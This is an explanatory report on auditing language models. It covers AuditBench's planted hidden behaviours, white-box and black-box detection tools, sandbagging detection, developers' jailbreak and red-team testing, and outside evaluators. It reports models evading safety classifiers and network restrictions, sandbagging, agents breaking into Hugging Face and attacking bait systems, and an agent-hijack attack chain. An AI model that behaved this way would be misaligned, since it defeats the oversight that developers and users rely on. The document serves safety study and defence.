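With most of the white-box tools, however, the investigator received a fixed set of readings from 50 general questions and couldn't ask for readings on an input of its choice. If a model changes its behaviour only for Anthropic researchers, its activations on general questions may contain little sign of that change. The analyst in the privacy example would instead have started from pairs of requests that had already produced different answers. AuditBench is therefore evidence against these white-box tools as supplied, but it doesn't test white-box analysis that starts from black-box findings.

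The case of the Anthropic researchers also shows how a black-box tool can find a hidden condition. In an earlier version of the paper, chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the scaffolded tool made the target write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 on one trained on conversations. The method worked because the invented messages contained traces of the planted condition. A tendency that developed by accident in ordinary training might not leave such traces.

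### Ready-made transcripts from Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic researchers. A tester gives it short descriptions of situations, called seeds, and an auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the target. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

For AuditBench, the researchers ran each of Petri's 106 standard seeds three times per target, for about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns. They kept the 50 that the judge scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The investigator could read summaries of all 50 and open any transcript in full.

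This comparison comes close to testing whether broad early tests help later testers, though the investigators were software, not people. Both had the same model, chat tools and writing budget, but only one had the earlier results. That investigator did worse, succeeding 30.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the other. It followed the themes of the earlier transcripts and explored less on its own, so it missed behaviours that the other investigator usually found.

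The average fell by less than one behaviour's share of the score, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the transcripts hurt performance. The change in which behaviours the investigator found is more informative. With the transcripts, the investigator did better on some behaviours that take several turns to appear, such as growing pep and agreement with mistaken users, which short exchanges often miss.

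The seeds account for much of the result. Most of them give the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with flattery or invented citations. The 50 transcripts therefore came from a narrow set of situations, though an investigator could easily mistake them for a survey of the target's behaviour. Selecting the most worrying or bizarre conversations probably narrowed the range further, since a mild political bias is neither worrying nor bizarre.

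Testers who hand over early results should therefore state which situations they tested as well as what they found. They could also run some investigators with the transcripts and some without, then combine the findings. Anthropic's earlier agents gained a lot from pooling their findings, and in AuditBench the two kinds of investigator found different behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would take about twice as much computation.

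### A clue about what to ask

The sparse autoencoder gave the investigator more useful early evidence. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder's output, which included features for AI governance and criticism of government. The features suggested a subject but not which side the model took, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared in the answers.

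The size of this gain is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported no successes with chat alone and three with the autoencoder, a difference that could easily be chance. Scepticism about regulation was also one of six behaviours the researchers had used to tune the tools, including the rule for which features to show. They then chose it as an illustration, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a typical case.

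White-box access wasn't essential either. In the earlier version, the investigator succeeded on this behaviour 14 times out of 16 with the activation oracle and all 16 times with the scaffolded user-message tool. The autoencoder and the user-message tool both helped by suggesting a question the investigator hadn't thought of, which it could then check by talking to the target. Petri's transcripts mostly suggested questions on the wrong subjects.

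### When good evidence doesn't help

An investigator can miss the planted behaviour even when a tool produces the right evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To study it, they also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a model read a tool's output and immediately made ten guesses at the behaviour. In another, a judge given the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was a strong clue. Tools that did well in these tests didn't always improve the investigations.

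One reason was that investigators used good tools too little. They typically requested user messages only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use the tool often. They also wasted forced openings on words the target would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolded versions avoid both problems by producing many varied inputs from one request.

The tools also produced false leads. Steering the target towards honesty often made it report faults that it didn't have, and investigators spent their time on these. On the hardest models, where the tools gave little real evidence, investigators with an extra tool often did worse than those with chat alone.

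Sometimes investigators had the right clue and still drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't give the target an impossible problem. The judge already knew the answer, which made the clue much easier to recognise.

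A developer choosing tools should therefore measure how often investigators succeed with each one, because a tool can look excellent to someone who already knows what it should reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may shrink with better investigators. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might use a noisy list of features well or be less easily led by Petri's transcripts. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that automated auditors can be sensitive to the context they receive, so a tool's results may vary with the background material.

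### A fault in the planted models

The models also had a behaviour that the researchers had not planted. In 20.3% of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned, the target finished its answer and then wrote a reply from an imaginary user. Almost all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the answer.

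The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The fault could have distorted the comparison because one tool works by getting the target to write user messages. The success rates in the table come from the corrected experiments, and the scaffolded tools still lead. Chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time in the original release, only slightly different from the corrected figure.

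The three retrained models that the researchers checked kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but they still sometimes invented facts or went off topic. An investigator could mistake these side effects for the planted behaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), by a different group, checked a smaller set of AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than plain Qwen3-14B did. Only seven of the 13 models passed. If a model rarely shows its behaviour, an audit may fail because the behaviour was poorly planted rather than because the tools are weak. The main AuditBench results used the Llama models, which all met the less strict standard of showing their behaviours more strongly than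 the original Llama did.

### How the planting affects the winner

Nearly all the evidence in these games comes from models researchers altered on purpose, and how they altered them can change which tools do well. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would favour white-box tools, but it can also damage a model in ways that make its activations harder to read.

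Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs of this damage. They took 80 small models that another team had trained to follow hidden decision rules, and planted the same rules again with a training method that preserved more of the original model's abilities. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule, though the recovery may not have caused the improvement.

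They also planted three biases in a model that answered medical questions, which gave them 163 usable versions, and had an automated auditor look for each bias. One bias made the model choose lower doses for Asian patients, and all three white-box tools they tried helped reveal it. Another made the model choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and steering made the auditor less successful at finding it. A developer who tested steering on only one of these biases could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

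Black-box audits tended to work better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) tested the same idea by controlling whether models explained their decisions truthfully. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When they were missing or false, it did worse than a white-box method that uses gradients to trace which parts of the input affected the decision.

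This may partly explain why the results of the games differ. Black-box tools do well when the target's output contains evidence of the behaviour, even without a confession. The scaffolded tools in AuditBench were good at eliciting such output. They would have less advantage against a behaviour that appears only under a condition nobody thinks to test. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits, including Petri's, missed a narrow planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served.

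### A newer method that uses the weights

White-box access can also help through methods that weren't among AuditBench's original tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of one model to each have a known behaviour. They then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An investigator can attach the same adapter to a new model built from the same original and ask that model about its behaviour.

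On AuditBench, investigators with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best of the original white-box tools. Shenoy and colleagues appear to have used the models from before the correction, so their 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% that the best scaffolded tool later reached. The result still suggests that a method with access to the weights can at least compete with the best black-box tools.

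The adapter also gave some signal in a game for which the UK AI Security Institute had trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Ten black-box and white-box detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter attached, the institute's two sandbagging models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which weren't sandbagging. This difference could justify further investigation, but it doesn't prove that a model is sandbagging.

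Like the sparse autoencoder's features, the adapter's answers are best treated as suggestions. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours when attached to a copy of the model from the original human game. Without the adapter, the copy's answers revealed only two. But the adapter's answers never included the objective behind the behaviours, which was to score well with the reward model. An investigator would still have to infer the objective from the 16 behaviours and test that inference in conversation.

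*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is also unclear how well any of these rankings apply to behaviours that nobody planted. A developer could test this with faults already found in its own released models. It could give new investigators an old version, withhold the history, and see which tools lead them to the known fault.

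## How developers and outside testers combine the methods

A company preparing to release a model can use several testing methods, but someone has to decide which results lead to further tests, which block the release and which the public may read. Anthropic and OpenAI are good cases to study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because of OpenAI's range of outside testing. Both companies describe their tests more fully than the order in which they ran them.

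### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The company normally tests several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and bases its final judgement on the release version and the trend in the earlier results. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself.

To assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic uses automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people with a task, red teaming by outside experts, and assessments by other organisations. It may skip the most laborious tests, such as the trials with people, when quicker tests indicate that a model is no more capable than one it has already assessed.

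Anthropic used more than automated scores to assess Opus 5. On automated chemical and biological tests, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field, and concluded that Opus 5 hadn't reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Opus 5 had reached the threshold for known weapons, but it applied the protections anyway, which made a precise answer less important.

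The card also assesses alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It presents the main evidence in this order:

1. Informal reports from pilot use, and monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic.
2. A review of training data.
3. The automated behavioural audit, along with tests by the UK AI Security Institute.
4. Narrower tests of honesty, including overconfidence and made-up facts.
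5. White-box analysis, and a check for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities.

The report presents the tests in this order, but they may have overlapped. The audit looks for bad behaviour. Anthropic put the white-box analysis under a heading about the reliability of the assessment, which suggests it was meant to help show whether the audit's results can be trusted, much as the steered audits of Opus 4.6 did.

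Monitoring of internal use found Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to get into a service illegitimately. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs included such attempts. Even at exactly 0.01%, 1,000 ordinary test conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one. An audit can improve those odds by creating situations likely to prompt such attempts, but testers have to think of the right situations first. Monitoring pilot use doesn't require testers to predict these situations, but it detects only behaviour that the monitors can recognise.

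### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two OpenAI posts, *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), let readers reconstruct part of the sequence.

OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use models like Astra internally, and a bad result can block that use. OpenAI also measured how dangerous Astra's hacking skills were. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a private test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In further tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires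 stronger safeguards during development and before release.

OpenAI then tested those safeguards with a set of cyber jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how many attacks the set contains or whether Astra had trained on similar ones.

OpenAI also reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked Astra with its latest automated red teamers. On 1 September it said the new automated round was still in progress, and two days later it said the round was done and released the model. At least part of the automated testing therefore came very late, to check repaired safeguards instead of to make a first search for weak domains. OpenAI had also used automated red teaming for a first search, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and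 extending its safeguards to cover them.

In the same sentence about GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions new classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. If OpenAI trained these classifiers on the jailbreaks that the automated search found, it used the results of black-box testing directly to build a white-box safeguard. OpenAI doesn't say it did this, and it could have used other data.

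OpenAI made the release decision itself, under its Preparedness Framework. At launch it planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A team is available around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information, which makes white-box methods more important. Astra could also underperform on an evaluation without being caught when testers told it to. OpenAI says developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Testers with grey-box access often rely on that reasoning, so they would be affected most if this trend continues.

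### Turning discoveries into regression tests

OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models as regression tests. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a two-stage way to build a collection of such tests, using an assistant inside clinical research software as its example.

In the exploration stage, people or automated attackers search for inputs that make the assistant break its rules on safety, privacy or scope. They sort the successful attacks and rewrite some as reproducible test cases. In the consolidation stage, they add these cases to fixed test suites. A small regression suite runs automatically whenever developers switch to a new model version, change the prompt templates or how retrieved documents are ranked, or make major changes to the document collection.

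Zhou's tests check the new answers for broken constraints, such as a weaker refusal or a newly leaked identifier, and don't require them to match the old answers word for word. The scheme is a design based on earlier research and product experience. It is a useful procedure, but it isn't evidence that test suites built this way catch more failures.

Many jailbreaks work only some of the time, so the suite has to run each one repeatedly. If a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts, there is about a 95% chance that it will succeed at least once in 14 runs. If a partial repair cuts its success rate to 5%, that chance falls to about 51%.

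OpenAI has also built tests from real incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it took the hardest tasks from the evaluation they had been running and added security systems as bait that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests, so a reader can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be.

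OpenAI followed the same approach with a model built for long-running tasks. After incidents during internal use, it paused the model and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Regression testing needs this kind of evidence, which connects test results with what happened afterwards. But OpenAI changed the model's training and monitoring at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

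The main weakness of a fixed test suite is that developers can train the model to pass it, as the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed with a retrained Llama model. Zhou recommends adding new attacks regularly because fixed sets become outdated. That won't solve the problem if developers immediately train the model on every new attack too.

Testers can withhold some of the failures they find, then use them to check whether a repair works against attack techniques the developers haven't seen. Suppose they have found 200 failures, ten from each of 20 techniques. They give the developers the 150 failures from 15 techniques and withhold the 50 from the other five. After training, the model fails two of the 150 known cases and 20 of the 50 withheld ones. Its overall failure rate is 11%, but the rate is 1.3% on the known cases and 40% on the withheld ones, so the repair works much less well against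 techniques that weren't used in training.

The testers should divide the failures by technique. Otherwise, one wording of a trick could end up in the training cases and another in the withheld cases. Once the developers have trained on the withheld cases, those cases no longer test the model against unfamiliar attacks, and the testers can find new ones only by searching again.

### Joint work with the US and UK institutes

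Outside testers can also join this cycle of attack and repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects with government bodies.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and act for its user. CAISI's experts found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that tested only the model, or only the surrounding software, could have missed the combined attack.

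The UK AI Security Institute began a longer project in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option to switch off some safeguards during tests.

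This was grey-box access. By switching off a filter, testers can find out whether it was the only thing stopping a jailbreak. If it was, the model needs repair even though the product as a whole passed.

The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the institute's findings. The project produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, fix how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further. The institute also found ways for harmful material to enter or leave the product without passing through moderation, which a white-box study of the model would not have revealed.

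The institute found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems by hand and with automated attacks. OpenAI used these jailbreaks to improve the monitors and then to test them, so a better score mainly shows that the known attacks stopped working. The difficulty of finding new jailbreaks is stronger evidence that the monitors improved. By the end of the project, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and the institute triggered many moderation flags while developing one.

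OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. It expects it would ban a real attacker because of the flags, although someone who spread the attempts over many accounts could be harder to catch. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger.

### Moving outside testers into the company

The institute tested prototypes over several months, but many outside testers have had much less time. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluations often covered only the final version, shortly before release. It adds that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a developer is using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model.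 A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o over several months, at different stages of its training. Together they spoke 45 languages, which helps fill the gaps that English-only test sets leave.

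Google and Meta have also opened internal models to outsiders. The nonprofit METR tested models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR could read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which unpublished evidence it could make public.

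In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo's access.

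| Organisation | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether training encourages models to undermine their safeguards, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it | Selected models and snapshots, relevant code and data, training records with reasoning and rewards, flagged behaviour, and approved staff |
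| **Goodfire** | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems, though the announcement gives few details |
| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | Snapshots it can query, and records of training, tests and monitoring from that run |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

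Only Goodfire's assignment centres on white-box analysis. METR can choose what to investigate within the agreed run. A second METR project would test OpenAI's monitors, but the two sides hadn't settled its scope. None of the four assignments is mainly about jailbreaks, so this programme adds to the kind of work the UK institute did but can't replace it.

Transluce's job resembles the coverage audits of benchmarks described earlier, but it covers a company's private tests. If those tests leave out a kind of deception, a good score is little evidence that a model avoids it. Transluce can look for such gaps by running some of its own tests on the same models.

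### Who controls access and publication

Outside testers depend on the developer for access, and OpenAI's agreements give the company a say in what testers can see, whom they can talk to and what evidence they can publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. OpenAI approves each participating Transluce staff member in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

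The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise during internal use. If Transluce found such a problem, the committee would learn about it, but the public might not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six researchers working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

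Both organisations can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Readers will then know that evidence is missing, though they may not be able to check a conclusion without it.

Critics consider these terms much weaker than Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

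The dispute continued after the work began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Apollo accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot, and that Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI was limiting the work to a single part of one model's training. If that is accurate, Apollo could report on that part but would have little basis for a general conclusion about OpenAI's models.

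Outside testers also need enough time to use the access they are given. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI in total. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An outside team with thousands of transcripts, like a tester with thousands of flagged answers, has too much material to review by hand.

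The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, to any written reasoning, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can exempt a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

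This is grey-box access, much like what the UK institute had in 2025. But it covers models already on the market, so it wouldn't address Apollo's concern about internal use. Signatories also agree not to train on evaluators' test inputs or the resulting outputs without permission. That rule helps keep outside tests useful, since a model trained on them could pass without being safer in general. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on advanced AI.

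### Dividing a fixed budget

Few testers have OpenAI's resources, so most have to decide how much of each method to use. The following example allocation uses invented costs and failure rates. Suppose the company with the general-purpose chatbot has 400 hours of staff time and $4,000 for computing. It has white-box access to its own model, and each automated test costs 10 cents, including the judge.

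| Stage | Staff time | Computing | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad automated test** | 80 hours | $1,200 | Confirmed failures by domain, near misses, and pairs of refused and answered requests |
| **Manual jailbreaking** | 180 hours | Negligible | New jailbreaks and the ideas behind them |
| **White-box analysis** | 80 hours | $1,000 | A tested explanation of one group of failures |
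| **Retest after repairs** | 60 hours | $1,270 | A decision on release, and new regression tests |
| **Total** | 400 hours | $3,470 | |

The automated test sends 1,000 inputs in each of 12 domains. If the chatbot fails on 2% of them, it produces 240 failures. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers would flag 216 real failures and 588 harmless answers. Reading all 804 at three minutes each takes about 40 hours. Reading 300 answers that the judge cleared takes another 15 hours, and setting up the test takes 25. The computing costs little compared with the reading. A judge that caught as many failures but wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless answers would cut the flags to about 334 and save more than 23 hours.

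Manual jailbreaking gets the largest share because people may find long conversations and unfamiliar tricks that the software never tries. For the first 40 hours, the testers work while the software runs but don't see its results, so that the results can't narrow their ideas. They spend the next 100 hours on domains where a failure would be severe but the software found few failures, and the last 40 on near misses.

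If testers find a universal jailbreak in the first six hours, as the UK institute's experts did with GPT-5.5, the company should fix it before they continue. Otherwise they could spend the remaining 174 hours of a 180-hour test finding variations on the same weakness.

White-box analysis starts once there are enough checked pairs to compare. The analyst takes one group of failures, such as requests for phone numbers that cite a family emergency, and looks for a difference inside the model that also holds for domains and attack methods she set aside.

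After the repairs, the software runs another 12,000 tests, half from a new search and half variations on the jailbreaks people found. If 0.5% now fail, the same judge would flag about 651 answers, which would take 33 hours to read. People attack the repaired chatbot by hand for the remaining 27 hours. Retesting 50 old failures 14 times each adds only $70.

In all, about 28% of the staff time goes to automated testing, 52% to manual jailbreaking and 20% to white-box analysis. An outside tester with only a chat window would have to spend the white-box hours on the other two methods. If after 30 hours the company's white-box analyst has found nothing that holds up on the cases she set aside, her remaining 50 hours would probably be better spent on manual jailbreaking.
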